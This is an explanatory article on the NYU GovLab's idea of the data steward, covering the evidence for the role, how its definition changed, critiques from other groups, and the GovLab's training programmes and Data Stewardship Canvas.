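# The GovLab's work on data stewardship and the data steward role

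## Why the GovLab wants organisations to appoint data stewards

The Governance Lab (GovLab) at New York University uses the term "data steward" for a person or team with the authority to open an organisation's data to outsiders for public benefit. For example, a phone company's steward might let aid agencies see where people went after an earthquake. The GovLab wants companies and public bodies to create this role, and since 2018 it has tried to build a profession around it.

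The GovLab is an action research centre at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering, so its staff help run the kinds of projects they study. Stefaan Verhulst, a co-founder, leads its data programme and wrote or co-wrote most of the texts in favour of data stewards. Much of the evidence for the role therefore comes from people who promote it.

The role grew out of the GovLab's work on data collaboratives, a term the GovLab coined in 2015, according to *New Report* (Zahuranec and Winowatan, 2019). A data collaborative is a partnership in which one party gives others working on a public problem access to its data or its skill in analysing data. *The Three Goals and Five Functions of Data Stewards* (Verhulst, 2018) gave some early examples. Aid workers used Facebook data on people's movements after natural disasters to get help to victims more efficiently. In Mexico, sales payments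 and cash-machine withdrawals recorded by the bank BBVA were used to measure people's economic resilience to disasters. Both projects reused, for a public purpose, data that the companies had collected in the course of business.

The term "data steward" already had another meaning in data management when the GovLab adopted it. There, a steward maintains the quality, definitions and standards of an organisation's data so that colleagues can rely on it. TDWI (2018), a training and research body for data professionals, argued that companies should give formal authority to the helpful employees who do this work informally, because their knowledge tends to get lost in old emails and half-remembered conversations when they leave. The GovLab makes a similar argument for a different job, in which the steward works mainly on partnerships with other organisations rather than on metadata.

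### From a duty to share to a job

The idea of appointing data stewards first appeared as one item in a larger programme. *Corporate Social Responsibility for a Data Age* (Verhulst, 2017) begins with the Nepal earthquake of April 2015. Ncell, the country's largest mobile operator, gave aggregated and de-identified phone data to Flowminder, a Swedish non-profit. Flowminder mapped where people had moved, and the government and relief organisations used the maps to direct aid.

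Verhulst drew from this a notion of "data responsibility", which he described as a new type of corporate social responsibility. It had three parts. Companies should share data when there is a clear case that sharing serves the public good. They should protect the people the data describes. In 2013 New York's taxi regulator released trip records that it believed were anonymous, but civic hackers soon worked out which taxis and drivers they concerned. And someone should act on what the data reveals, since Brazil still had widespread corruption despite its much-visited portal on federal spending. The article, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, ended with four recommendations, including that organisations hire data stewards to decide what data to share and when, and how to protect and act on it.

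Verhulst and Young made the fuller argument in *How the Data That Internet Companies Collect Can Be Used*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in January 2018. They started from the fact that companies collect most of today's data and guard it for competitive advantage, so only a narrow group of experts ever analyses it. Outsiders who want access must negotiate. Companies rarely employ anyone to handle such requests, so each partnership takes a great deal of time, draws on no shared practices and depends on whoever inside the company has chosen to champion it. When that person moves to another post, the partnership is liable to end.

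Verhulst added later that year that many ambitious projects collapse after a first pilot. He proposed making stewardship a recognised corporate function with its own methods and tools. Sharing could then become routine, because requests would reach someone with the authority to answer them and organisations would not have to start from scratch each time.

It is plausible that projects end when their champions leave, but creating a new post might not save them, since a company that doesn't want to share data has no obvious reason to hire someone to do it. Verhulst and Young replied that sharing also benefits the company that shares. Their article drew on a report that the GovLab had developed with Facebook, and it described Facebook's own Data for Good programme as a promising start. The Hewlett Foundation, a large American philanthropy, then funded a two-year project on professionalising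 data stewardship.

By September 2018, Verhulst could name six companies that had recently created steward-like roles, often under other titles: Mastercard, Facebook, LinkedIn, Uber, Cloudera and Digital Globe. He also complained that people kept confusing these roles with those of chief privacy, data or security officers.

### Does a steward decide whether a project succeeds?

The 2018 article listed empowered data stewards inside the organisation that holds the data as one of several conditions for success. The others were a clearly stated problem, the recipient's technical capacity, trust and usable data. Eighteen months later, the GovLab's position paper on the role, *Wanted* (Verhulst, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2020), reported that in research on "hundreds of data collaboratives", the factor that seemed to determine success "above all others" was whether organisations had such stewards.

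The paper gives no figures for this and does not report how many of the collaboratives had a steward, what counted as success, or how often projects without one failed. Most of its pages describe the steward's duties and match them to existing executive posts.

The number is a little imprecise. Verhulst told a New York City Council committee in February 2019 that the GovLab's repository held more than 150 examples (Verhulst, 2019, *Co-founder and Chief R&D Officer Stefaan Verhulst Provides Testimony*), and he gave the same figure in a Project Syndicate article that August (Verhulst, 2019). The collection may well have grown by March 2020. The likeliest basis for the claim is *Leveraging Private Data for Public Good* (Verhulst, Young and colleagues, 2019), an October 2019 report subtitled as a descriptive analysis and typology. A typology sorts cases into kinds, but learning whether stewards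 make the difference would require comparing collaboratives that had them with similar ones that did not. The GovLab does not appear to have published such a comparison.

Even a careful count of the repository would be skewed by how projects are selected. The GovLab's *The Emergence of Data Collaboratives…in Numbers* describes the collection as a "curated universe" from which to extract best practices. Projects that got far enough to attract notice are more likely to be included than projects that ended in a first meeting because nobody at the company would take them on. Those early failures would best support the GovLab's argument. Projects that failed despite having a capable steward would count against it, and they are also easy to miss. Verhulst wrote in 2018 that the GovLab had come across many failures, but he did not name them.

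The GovLab's definition of a steward is also a problem, because it covers any people or teams with the power to initiate, facilitate and coordinate a collaborative, whatever their title. Someone must have done those things in almost any collaborative, so a researcher who looks back at a successful one will nearly always find a steward. Where a company has created a formal post, its leaders' commitment to sharing data may explain both the post and the project's success.

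Verhulst and colleagues also noted that an expert group advising the European Commission had called data stewards a key success factor. But the group described them as individuals or teams "empowered to proactively initiate, facilitate and coordinate" sharing, which is word for word what Verhulst had published in September 2018. The group seems much more likely to have adopted the GovLab's idea than to have reached it independently.

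Better evidence comes from a 2024 study from Milan, *Designing data collaboratives' governance dimensions for long-term stability*. Bartolomucci and Bartalucci studied 16 collaboratives, of which 13 were still running, one had suspended its work and two had shut down. They interviewed representatives of 14 and relied on documents for the two that had closed. They agree with the GovLab that such partnerships often fail to get past the pilot stage, and their findings about individual leaders fit its diagnosis quite well. In the California Data Collaborative, a partnership of water suppliers, trust in one person got the project going. Such trust helps at the beginning but becomes a danger later, so the researchers advise partnerships to move leadership and trust from the individual to the organisation. A health project called the T1D Index did something similar with a written memorandum, which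 kept its partners committed even though some changed presidents every year.

However, Bartolomucci and Bartalucci do not list a steward inside the data-holding organisation among the 18 features they connect with stability, which include a clear need, a dedicated and neutral intermediary, written agreements and a source of revenue. This does not refute the GovLab, because most of the interviewees worked for intermediaries. The researchers concede that this may have inflated the importance of intermediaries, and interviews with more data holders might have shown that stewards matter too. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt the ranking, because if organisations can outlast their champions through a contract or a neutral third party, a steward is one of several solutions.

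### The New York City Recovery Data Partnership

One of the GovLab's case studies describes how New York City asked companies and non-profits in July 2020 for data that might help it respond to Covid-19 and recover from it. The city received weekly property-market figures from StreetEasy, measures of hiring from LinkedIn, foot-traffic data by neighbourhood from Foursquare, and rates of illness from Kinsa's smart thermometers.

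The work had begun that spring with Joseph Berkman-Breen, a policy adviser in the mayor's office, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *NYC's Recovery Data Partnership*, a Harvard account that draws on interviews with the officials involved. He was looking for useful datasets while companies were contacting the city with offers of help. Kelly Jin, the city's chief analytics officer, heard about his efforts and joined him. At first they made separate deals, each supplying one agency with data for one purpose. This was slow, and other agencies could not use the data.

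They replaced the individual negotiations with a standard agreement that required partners to collect their data with lawful consent, make their participation public and document what the data could and could not show. They also replaced the separate deliveries with a shared repository. An agency that wanted data had to explain in an application how its work related to Covid-19, what other data it would bring in and who would handle the data. StateScoop's *Private NYC coalition to share data with city for pandemic recovery* named Jin and the directors of the city's policy and operations offices as reviewers of these applications, and the city's privacy officials examined the datasets and agreements before any new partner joined.

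So the steward's work fell to a group of senior officials supported by lawyers and analysts. In *Data Collaborative Case Study*, the GovLab's summary of the case, Zahuranec credits this group with recruiting partners and winning support inside the city government. Zahuranec also cites the push from the crisis, responsive suppliers and users, technical capacity and a network of peers. The technical capacity came partly from the Department of City Planning, whose engineers built the systems that cleaned the data and made it accessible. The city's emergency managers built a daily dashboard on the pandemic response and a weekly one on recovery in areas such as housing and transport. City Planning also sent other agencies regular updates on movement around the city.

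However, Zahuranec also lists the limitations of the data, the difficulty of compiling complex datasets and a shortage of resources. The partners gave their data free of charge, and at a GovLab event in March 2019 Adrienne Schmoeker, a city official who later helped to present the partnership, had warned that the city could become dependent on donated data and suffer if the donations stopped (Zahuranec and Shaw, 2019, *From Open Data to Data Collaboratives*). The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Recovery Data Partnership* entry now lists the project as inactive. The city designed it for short-term needs, so its end does not prove that it failed, but Jin had hoped that it would set a precedent for normal times.

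The case is mixed evidence for the GovLab's argument. It illustrates very well how a team with authority can turn one-off deals into a repeatable procedure. It is much less relevant to the 2020 claim, which concerns people inside the organisations that hold the data. In New York the coordinators worked for the recipient, and the GovLab itself classifies the arrangement as a "trusted intermediary". At least one supplier, Cuebiq, which provided mobility data, did have its own steward. Winowatan's *Data Collaborative Case Study*, on another of the GovLab's cases, describes the director's post that Cuebiq had created for research partnerships and "data for good". A test of the claim would need to establish whether companies with such a post joined sooner or stayed longer than the others. The pandemic complicates matters further, because companies were volunteering data before the partnership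 existed.

The GovLab also had ties to the project. The City of New York's *Mayor de Blasio Announces Launch of the NYC Recovery Data Partnership* quotes Verhulst praising it and identifies him as one of its advisers. The Harvard account confirms the main facts about how the partnership worked, though it too relies on the officials who ran it. Neither account measures whether the city made better decisions as a result.

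### The trouble with corporate responsibility

Because Verhulst presented data responsibility as a form of corporate social responsibility, it is open to the same criticisms. *Data responsibility, corporate social responsibility, and corporate digital responsibility* (van der Merwe and Al Achkar, 2022) sets these out in a commentary that does not discuss stewards but is directly relevant to them. It argues that companies design these schemes themselves, can treat them as public relations, and use them to persuade legislators that binding rules are unnecessary. Even when one company behaves well, its competitors are not obliged to follow, so practice remains uneven. The commentary's main example is the Oversight Board that Facebook created to review its content decisions. The board's rulings cover only the case in hand, and Facebook can ignore its recommendations.

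Susan Ariel Aaronson, a scholar of data governance, makes a related criticism in CIGI's *Could a Global "Wicked Problems Agency" Incentivize Data Sharing?* (2023), where she calls data stewardship a new form of corporate social responsibility. She points out that corporate data-for-good programmes depend on the support of management, which may lose interest when business is bad, and that neither these programmes nor stewardship can change the market conditions that discourage sharing.

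The GovLab has a partial answer. Van der Merwe and Al Achkar want companies to build responsibility for data into their whole business instead of adding it as an afterthought. Appointing a senior person with a budget and a mandate is one way to do that. A steward is also compatible with regulation. If a law required a company to share certain data, someone there would still have to find it, judge the risks and deal with the recipient.

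The question of power is harder to answer because a steward works for the company, and nothing in the GovLab's proposal lets an outsider overrule a refusal to share or punish careless sharing. Verhulst and colleagues tie the role more closely to commercial interests. They blame the collapse of pilots on a lack of connection to the core business, and they ask the steward to provide that connection by making the business case. This may help projects last longer, but it also means that companies are most likely to share the data whose release suits them. Verhulst and colleagues compare the steward to the chief sustainability officer, a post that spread through large companies from the early 2000s, but Van der Merwe and Al Achkar cite environmental and climate protection as a field in which voluntary corporate responsibility has failed.

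## How the GovLab defines the data steward's job

In September 2018 Verhulst gave data stewards three goals (collaborate, protect and act) and five functions for pursuing them. The GovLab has since reworded both lists several times but kept their outline. The first two goals come from his earlier notion of data responsibility, which included duties to share data when this clearly serves the public good and to prevent harm in doing so. Verhulst wanted stewards to protect customers, the wider public, the people whose data the company shares and "corporate interests", but he did not say whose interests come first when they conflict.

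An invented example shows what the five functions involve. A river floods part of a city, and the city's emergency office asks a phone company for data on where residents have gone. The steward begins with partnership and community engagement, asking what decisions the data would inform, perhaps where to open shelters, and whether the city has analysts who can use it. Verhulst and colleagues, who expanded the definition in 2020, suggest vetting such requests for strategic fit, likely impact, demands on staff and privacy risk. The steward also talks to people in the flooded districts, because this function covers anyone with a stake in how outsiders use the data.

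The steward then handles internal coordination, which means getting the company's lawyers, engineers, marketers and sales staff all to agree, and finding a data scientist to do the work. The sales team may object if it already sells similar data to retailers.

One of the steward's functions is "data audit, ethics and assessment of value and risk", which involves establishing which records the company holds and in what form it can safely release them. Hourly counts of phones in each district might give the city enough information without exposing anyone's movements. Alternatively, the city's analysts could work inside a controlled environment that the company runs. The steward also looks for bias. The counts would miss people who have no phone or whose phone died in the flood, so the city might send too little help to their districts.

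The steward is also the project's public face, communicating the findings and explaining to customers and officials how the company used the data and what good it did. Finally, the steward tries to sustain the collaboration, for example by turning the emergency deal into a standing agreement before the next flood. That takes money the steward may not control, so part of the job is persuading managers or outside funders to pay.

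### How the definition changed

In 2018, the GovLab used "act" to mean looking for partners better placed than the company to draw value from its data. In 2020, Verhulst and colleagues used it to mean making sure that somebody uses the results, because too many projects stopped after producing an insight. The phone company's steward could have met the 2018 goal by finding a university team to map the evacuation, but under the 2020 definition the steward must also make sure that the city uses the maps.

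This is a sensible correction, but it makes stewards responsible for decisions that other people take. A phone company cannot tell a city where to open its shelters. Its steward can at most favour requests from people who have a decision to make and the means to carry it out. In the 2020 paper, Richard Benjamins of the telecoms company Telefónica and Juan Murillo Arias of the bank BBVA advised stewards to set criteria for choosing questions, which amount to whether a project is desirable, feasible and sustainable.

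In March 2023 the GovLab and The Data Tank, a Brussels non-profit that Verhulst co-founded, published a draft job specification for comment. It kept the earlier headings but changed the audit function to "audit, assessment and governance" and added "data operations" to internal coordination. It also gave stewards the task of helping to establish a "social license" for reusing data, which Verhulst had not named in 2018. The term means acceptance by the people concerned, beyond what the law requires.

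By 2025 the word "stewardship" was used so widely that *Data Stewardship Decoded* (Verhulst, 2025) distinguished four meanings: a set of skills, a role inside an organisation, an intermediary organisation that connects data holders with users, and a set of principles for looking after data. The best known of these principles are the FAIR principles, which require data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Verhulst added "AI readiness", meaning that data should also meet the technical and ethical requirements of AI systems. He restated the steward's five functions as competencies, which are easier for a team to share than a job title.

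*Data Stewards Trends to Watch July 2025 Session* (Behluli, 2025) lists the five functions as the GovLab and The Data Tank now teach them, each with a guiding question. Verhulst published a list of seven in January 2026. The versions correspond roughly as follows.

| 2018 and 2020 | July 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership and community engagement | Stewarding partners | Stakeholder and partner engagement |
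| Internal coordination and staff engagement | Stewarding internal processes and relations | No separate function |
| Data audit, ethics and assessment of value and risk | Stewarding data and questions | Purpose and problem definition; data assessment and readiness; risk, ethics and protection; access design and governance |
| Dissemination and communication of findings | Stewarding insights | Value realisation and action |
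| Nurturing collaboratives to sustainability | Stewarding sustainability | Learning and adaptation, in part |

The steward's work on results has changed the most. In 2018 it was about publicity. By July 2025 the guiding question was how to turn data into "decision intelligence", so the list of functions now reflected the new meaning of "act". The 2026 version gives much more space to choices made before any data moves, such as which problem justifies reuse and what kind of access is safe.

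### Strategic stewardship and the data winter

The seven functions come from *The Case for Strategic Data Stewardship* (Verhulst, 2026), which argues that the job has become urgent because the world is entering a "data winter", in which data remains plentiful but the legitimate ways for scientists, public bodies and charities to use it are disappearing. Data holders fear misuse and are unsure of the rules. The race to train AI has also made them more protective, and it concentrates access in a few powerful companies. *The Emergence of a Data Winter*, a separate paper by Verhulst, lists eight causes, including cuts to government open data programmes, growing aversion to risk and the hoarding of data in response to generative AI.

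Writing in 2026, Verhulst describes aid organisations that cannot get mobility data in a crisis and health agencies shut out of social data, but he names no cases and gives no figures for the decline. Even if he is right about the trend, stewards could reverse only some of it. A steward may well help an organisation that refuses requests out of caution, because someone would then have the job of working out whether a particular use is safe, but can do much less about a government that has cut its data budget or a company that withholds its data because AI developers will pay for it.

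Verhulst's diagnosis of data governance is more persuasive. Governance rules settle who may use data and under what conditions, and he thinks their main failure is "not that it protects too much, but that it enables too little". He argues that organisations often refuse to share data they could lawfully share because no one is responsible for making sharing feasible and worthwhile. This extends the 2018 argument about unanswered requests to whole organisations and to arrangements in which many depend on data that no single body controls.

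The word "strategic" is meant to distinguish the GovLab's steward from the older, inward-facing kind, which Verhulst divides into types using a list from the National Academies. Business stewards look after the meaning and quality of data in their own field, technical stewards keep data secure and available, and coordinating stewards settle problems between departments. He insists that strategic stewardship is neither a new name for compliance work nor a more senior version of these jobs.

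However, little of it is new compared with the GovLab's earlier texts. Its three principles for reuse already appeared in the 2020 paper, which defined data stewardship as the "systematic, sustainable and responsible management of data for public benefit". Verhulst has since added environmental impact assessments to sustainability and a social licence to responsibility. The new adjective is probably there because people still use "data steward" in its older sense, despite the attempt to redefine it.

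The job has also kept growing. The GovLab's *Data Stewardship as Environmental Stewardship* proposes that stewards reduce digital waste and adopt green computing standards. Verhulst's *From Data Ambition to Public Value* defines stewardship for governments as governing public data as a "shared civic asset", which includes much of what others would call data governance. Each addition is reasonable alone, but together they make it harder for an employer to know whom to hire or how to judge a steward's work.

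Verhulst reports that a Canadian national standard on data stewardship recognises the three responsibilities: collaborating, protecting and acting. *Revised National Standard Strengthens Guidance for Responsible Data Stewardship in Canada* (2026), the Digital Governance Standards Institute's announcement of the latest revision, instead lists the standard's contents as leadership, legal compliance, accountability, management, data users' requirements and public engagement. The revision also allows for AI agents that carry out some of a steward's activities. The GovLab's definition depends on authority and trusted relationships, so software could take over the audit more easily than the negotiations.

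### Where the steward sits

Verhulst and colleagues argued in 2020 that the steward should be one of the organisation's top executives. They had matched the five functions to existing posts and found the job spread across several of them. Chief strategy officers and managers of corporate social responsibility deal with partners, and chief operating officers coordinate staff. Lawyers, privacy officers and data officers assess risk, communications directors speak to the public, and finance chiefs decide what gets money. They argued that this division makes collaboratives hard to start and harder to maintain, and found it "hard to believe" that anyone but a respected senior executive could bring the work together.

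The management literature's descriptions of these executives' jobs establish the overlap quite well, but they do not show that a new executive would coordinate the work better than an existing one or a middle manager with the chief executive's backing. New York's recovery partnership, for instance, relied on officials who already had other jobs. The comparison with chief sustainability officers makes a chief data steward conceivable, but it does not show that the post would change a company's behaviour.

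The 2025 paper distinguishes the data steward from the chief data officer, the closest existing post, who is responsible for managing and exploiting data within the organisation. At the flooded city's phone company, the chief data officer might use movement data to decide where to build masts, while the steward would look for people outside the company who could use the same data for a public purpose. The two would still need to work together, because the steward can hardly offer outsiders data that nobody has cleaned or documented.

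Verhulst has since become less attached to the idea of an executive post. In 2026 he wrote that organisations may care less about formal titles than about who performs which tasks, and he presented stewardship as an institutional function alongside governance, IT and security. The GovLab's planning method, the Data Stewardship Canvas, takes the same approach. This suits small organisations that cannot afford another executive, but it is in tension with the 2020 argument that efforts failed because the work was scattered across departments. An organisation that divides seven functions among seven existing employees may have the same problem unless one person has the authority to make the final decision.

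### Promoter and guardian

Every version of the job asks the same person or team to promote data reuse and to guard against its harms, and these duties can conflict. The phone company's steward finds the partner, argues for the project inside the company, raises money for it and announces its success, but also decides whether it is too dangerous to go ahead. A steward whose reputation depends on completed collaborations has a reason to play down the risks. But a steward who is held responsible for every leak may prefer to refuse projects.

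There is a case for making the same person responsible for protecting data and for enabling its use. An official who only guards data has nothing to gain by agreeing to a request, but one who also understands what the city needs can look for a safer way to meet it, such as providing counts instead of individual records. The GovLab's texts also call for this balance. In *Misuse versus Missed use*, Verhulst and Benjamins list balancing risks and opportunities among the most important competencies of chief data stewards, and in 2024 they recommended the role as a model for the chief AI officers whom the US government had told its agencies to appoint. But they worry more about too much caution than too little. They want to avoid "overly-cautious risk aversion", and in 2026 Verhulst similarly complained that governance puts preventing misuse ahead of preventing missed use.

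The texts include some checks on the steward, who needs approval from the legal team, works with the chief privacy officer, and should help set up measures of benefit and harm that outsiders validate. Verhulst also describes governance and stewardship as complementary layers, in which governance sets the rules and stewards make them workable. But he and his colleagues don't provide a procedure for resolving disagreements. If the steward wants to release the flood data and the privacy officer does not, the job's definition doesn't establish who decides. The combination seems workable if the privacy officer can veto a release and does not report to the steward, but without a veto the company would be relying on the steward's character.

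### Creating a social licence

Tim Davies made the most pointed criticism of the 2023 draft in *How should data stewards support collective and participatory data governance practice?*, written for Connected by Data, which promotes a collective say in how data is governed. The draft asked stewards to set up procedures "to create and sustain" a social licence for reuse. Davies objected that an organisation cannot assume it can create public acceptance. He argued that it must first learn what people already think, and may have to change its plans as a result. Otherwise, he warned, the steward's job leans towards public relations.

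The history of the term "social license" partly supports his worry. According to an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, it emerged in the 1990s to describe the backing that mining and other extractive companies needed from local people and other groups before starting work. Those companies already knew what they wanted to do when they sought that backing. In its 2020 paper, the GovLab had also told stewards to be ready to "frame a compelling story" about their projects, in a passage that mentions improving how people perceive the use of data.

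Davies proposed three changes to the draft's wording. Stewards should "understand, develop and sustain" a social licence. They should practise participatory governance with communities that contribute to the data or are affected by it, instead of the draft's transparency and engagement with "data-producing customers and communities". They should also keep their own organisation informed of what communities think, in addition to keeping partners informed.

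After the flood, the difference would matter to residents without phones. They do not appear in the company's data, yet they could lose out if the city sends help where the phones are. A steward who consults only customers would never hear from them. Davies also wanted stewards to have skills in consultation and public deliberation. The draft asked for skills in human-centred design. He pointed out that this kind of user research can show how to make a system work better for its users, but does not establish whether the public wants the system.

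The GovLab's later texts come somewhat closer to his view. In 2025 Verhulst wrote about establishing a social licence "through community deliberations", and the guiding question on partners that July was about what people want done with their data. The GovLab's *Reimagining Data Governance for AI*, an April 2025 report with the French development agency AFD, proposes that communities define acceptable uses through continuing negotiation instead of giving consent once. The GovLab's *A Facilitator's Guide to Establishing a Social License for Data Reuse* summarises the three phases of this process: establishing people's preferences, documenting them as clear terms, then enforcing and revisiting those terms.

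In *Participatory Approaches to Responsible Data Reuse and Establishing a Social License*, Verhulst, Zahuranec and Zable describe the GovLab's "Data Assembly" in New York, which brought citizens together to set conditions for reusing mobile phone data.

Davies's point about where to begin has largely been accepted, at least on paper, but his larger concern, that affected people should have a voice in the decision, is only partly met. Deliberation gives people influence if the company must follow the result or publicly explain why it hasn't, and the steward's list of functions includes no such obligation. The enforcement phase comes closest, but it belongs to a separate method, and an employer can appoint a steward without adopting that method. Verhulst also still uses the old vocabulary in his 2026 conclusion, where he expects strategic stewards to "build the social license" that data projects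 need.

### Stewards who work for the public

Other organisations put people's control over data at the centre of stewardship. *Participatory data stewardship* (2021), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, defines stewardship as using, collecting and managing data in a "participatory and rights-preserving way". The institute analysed more than 100 cases and arranged the ways of involving people on a scale adapted from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation". At the lowest level, an organisation only informs people about its use of their data. At higher levels it consults them, involves them or collaborates with them, and at the top they make the decisions and the organisation assists. The institute's steward must also put the interests of people and society ahead of the organisation's own, whereas the GovLab's steward protects corporate interests along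 with everyone else's.

Researchers at the Aapti Institute, a think tank in Bangalore, take a similar view. Sridharan and Girish describe stewardship as making data available for responsible use without compromising the agency of the people and communities who produce it. Ramesh and Kapoor's *Principles for Revenue Models of Data Stewardship* describes the steward as an intermediary who works on behalf of users, and identifies finding a business model that keeps the steward loyal to them as a central difficulty.

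The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *What is data stewardship, and how could it address questions of power* (2021) gives the strictest definition. It requires stewards to be independent and free of any conflict of interest, so the phone company's employee would not qualify. Stewards owe the people they represent the same kind of loyalty a doctor owes a patient. A person with diabetes, for example, could let such a steward decide which researchers may use their medical data.

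These groups are to some extent working on a different problem, people's lack of say over data about them, whereas the GovLab is concerned with useful data that companies keep to themselves. Verhulst's 2025 paper acknowledges the rival positions, and his four meanings allow for a steward that is an independent intermediary. A company's steward could negotiate with one who represents the residents. But a company that appoints only its own steward meets the GovLab's definition without giving the residents any new power.

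In *Participatory and inclusive data stewardship*, a review for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Field Reid and Modhvadia (2024) observe the same split between top-down schemes that try to extract value from data and community-led ones that challenge the power of those who hold it. They call it "data stewardship washing" when schemes use the language of stewardship but accept no accountability to the people affected. Most of the participatory examples they found were data trusts, in which trustees manage data rights for a group. People with experience of stewardship projects told them of persistent shortages of money and staff. More participation did not always bring more power, since some projects take data that people have volunteered and give them little control over its use. Field Reid and Modhvadia concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to judge whether the aims of participatory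 stewardship are realistic.

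## The Data Stewards Network and the Data Stewards Academy

The GovLab first tried to build a profession by bringing together people who already did the job. On 8 May 2018 it held a small meeting at the Cloudera Foundation's offices in San Francisco. According to Verhulst, in *Data Stewards*, the guests included staff from LinkedIn, Facebook, Uber, Mastercard and the satellite-imagery company DigitalGlobe. They discussed the harm that can follow when a company keeps useful data to itself, and some warned that new regulation might soon discourage companies from working with outsiders on data.

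Eight days later the GovLab used Hewlett Foundation funding to launch a website for a Data Stewards Network. According to *Data Stewards* (2018), the GovLab and two partners, BrightFront Group and Adapt, would find out what stewards in companies needed, put them in touch with one another, and develop tools to cut the time and cost of setting up a data collaborative. The plan also included a Data Steward of the Year award.

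Verhulst wrote in 2018 that the GovLab was building a directory of existing stewards and a database of case studies. An up-to-date directory would be a good test of whether the profession is growing, because it would show how many companies have a steward and whether they replace stewards who leave. The GovLab's *Introducing DataStewards.net* (2026), which includes a short history of the network, gives the number of learners and guest lecturers but not the number of people working as stewards.

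The network also met in person, at "Data Stewards Camps" in San Francisco, Cape Town and London. The GovLab organised the London camp, a half-day event for people from the private sector, with the Open Data Institute. Young's *Data Stewards Camp London* lists its topics as companies' incentives to use their data in the public interest and ways of governing partnerships between sectors. Verhulst and colleagues credit the camps with "invaluable input" to their 2020 definition of the data steward role.

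### What became of the company teams

Of the six companies Verhulst listed in 2018 as having steward-like teams, five sent people to the first meeting, and the foundation of the sixth, Cloudera, hosted it. (The version of his article on the website Apolitical also lists Google.) The list is therefore better evidence of whom the GovLab knew than of how common the role was.

Facebook's Data for Good programme was still running in late 2024, after the company had become Meta. Alex Pompe, who worked on the programme, gave a guest lecture for a course that The Data Tank ran in Turin. The course timetable, Collegio Carlo Alberto's *Data Stewards Bootcamp* (2024), also lists a talk by JoAnn Stonier of Mastercard on philanthropy and data sharing by companies. In 2020 the GovLab had introduced Stonier as Mastercard's chief data officer, the role it most carefully distinguishes from the data steward's.

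LinkedIn gave hiring data to New York's recovery partnership in 2020. In 2023, LinkedIn and six other companies, including its owner Microsoft, committed to making their data more open, as Wray (2023) reported in *NYU seeks to advance data collaboration in cities*.

At least two of the six companies were still doing this kind of work six years later, which counts against the suspicion that they would drop it once the novelty wore off. But this is weak evidence that they treat the function as permanent. A guest lecture is little evidence of a team's size, budget or ability to overrule the sales department, and companies that had closed their programmes would be unlikely to send a lecturer. LinkedIn's pledge does not show that it has a data steward. A fuller test would also follow the teams at Uber, Cloudera and DigitalGlobe.

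### From network to academy

In 2020 the GovLab began to train stewards as well as look for them. That spring it had launched the Open Data Policy Lab, a Microsoft-supported programme to help officials and companies make data available for reuse. The lab ran the Data Stewards Academy, and *ANNOUNCING* (2020) introduced the academy's first executive course that November. The free online course lasted eight weeks and required four to five hours of work a week. The GovLab wanted applicants to have several years' leadership experience and a letter of support from their organisation.

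Twenty people took part between January and April 2021, and more than 30 outside experts gave lectures. Each participant produced a "data reuse strategy", a plan for how their organisation could use data again for a public purpose. The GovLab then put the course materials online for anyone to study on their own, according to the GovLab's *A Selection of Activities, Achievements, and Future Priorities on the First Anniversary* (2021).

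Later courses had more specific audiences. The third was the first to focus on the Eastern Hemisphere, and in 2023 the academy ran a course on reusing data in cities. The 2023 course offered 20 free places, again with Microsoft's support. Schmoeker's *Announcing the first Data Stewards Academy Executive Education Course* names participants from sixteen countries, including a water official from Winnipeg and a researcher from Bhutan. NYU Tandon's *The Data Stewards Academy Executive Education Course is making cities better* describes their projects, which dealt with problems such as domestic abuse, the strain of mass tourism and providing basic services to remote settlements.

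In 2024 Verhulst also made a one-hour video course with LinkedIn Learning, and The Data Tank began running shorter "bootcamps", either in person or partly online. The GovLab worked with The Data Tank on the bootcamps and ran a course for officials in Maryland. The Data Stewards Academy lists a different main funder for almost every place.

| Course | Participants | Main funder |
|---|---|---|
| Four online courses, from 2021 | 80 | Microsoft |
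| Berlin, June 2024 | 14 | Bertelsmann Stiftung |
| Turin, November to December 2024 | 13 | Fondazione Compagnia di San Paolo |
| Zürich and Bern, May 2025 | 21 | Hasler Stiftung |
| Maryland, 2025 | 17 | Maryland Department of Information Technology |
| Berlin, October to November 2025 | 19 | Bertelsmann Stiftung |
| Milan, March 2026 | 20 to 25 expected | Cariplo Foundation |

The audience has changed since 2018. The network was for people inside companies that hold valuable data, but both Berlin courses were for civil society and the Maryland course was for state officials. Most of the 2023 group worked for public bodies, charities or research institutes, and none came from a large technology, telecoms or payments company. Training people who request data does little about the shortage of people inside companies to answer those requests, though they may well need the training, since a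 partnership also depends on someone who can ask for the right data and use it.

In March 2026 the GovLab and The Data Tank launched DataStewards.net as a home for all their training. The Data Stewards Network had used the same web address in 2018 to connect stewards in companies. The site now offers bootcamps, short masterclasses and an alumni community, as well as services for single organisations. The Data Stewards Academy's *Data Stewardship for an AI Era* lists these services as private courses, 90-minute executive briefings and consulting projects of 6 to 12 weeks, with prices on request. If organisations buy them, the main promoters of the data steward role will also have a financial interest in demand for it.

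### The Data Stewardship Canvas

The courses follow the Data Stewardship Canvas, which takes participants from a public problem to a strategy for reusing data. Mark Herringer, who took the 2024 Berlin course, leads Healthsites.io, which publishes open data on the location of clinics and hospitals worldwide. He told an alumni panel in autumn 2024 that he still goes back to the Canvas, according to The Data Tank's *Data Stewards* (2024).

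The method begins with demand for data. Participants define a problem, identify whom it affects and turn it into a question that data could help answer. Herringer had long argued for open data, but had found that organisations did not always use published data. Using the Canvas, Healthsites.io might first ask what a health ministry needs to know about its clinics before a vaccination campaign.

Participants then assess supply by asking what data exists, who holds it, how good it is and how little of it would be enough. The academy calls the smallest sufficient amount "minimum viable data". For the vaccination campaign, a list of open clinics and their locations might be enough, without patients' records. Healthsites.io relies on communities to check its entries. Where data is missing, the academy teaches participants to consider substitutes, such as a related measure or synthetic data, which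 is generated to resemble real data.

Next they match demand with supply by choosing who gets access, under what rules and through what technology. This was fairly simple for Healthsites.io because its data is open. Users can download it from the website, connect their own software to it or find it on the Humanitarian Data Exchange, a shared library of data for aid work. A hospital sharing personal records would need a contract and probably a secure place for outsiders to analyze them.

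The value proposition sets out who would benefit, what the project would cost and why the data holder should take part. It includes a theory of change, which explains how access to the data would lead to the intended improvement. Herringer's training led him to align supply, demand and value in his plans for growth, and Healthsites.io has since sought money from impact investors, who want a social benefit as well as a financial return.

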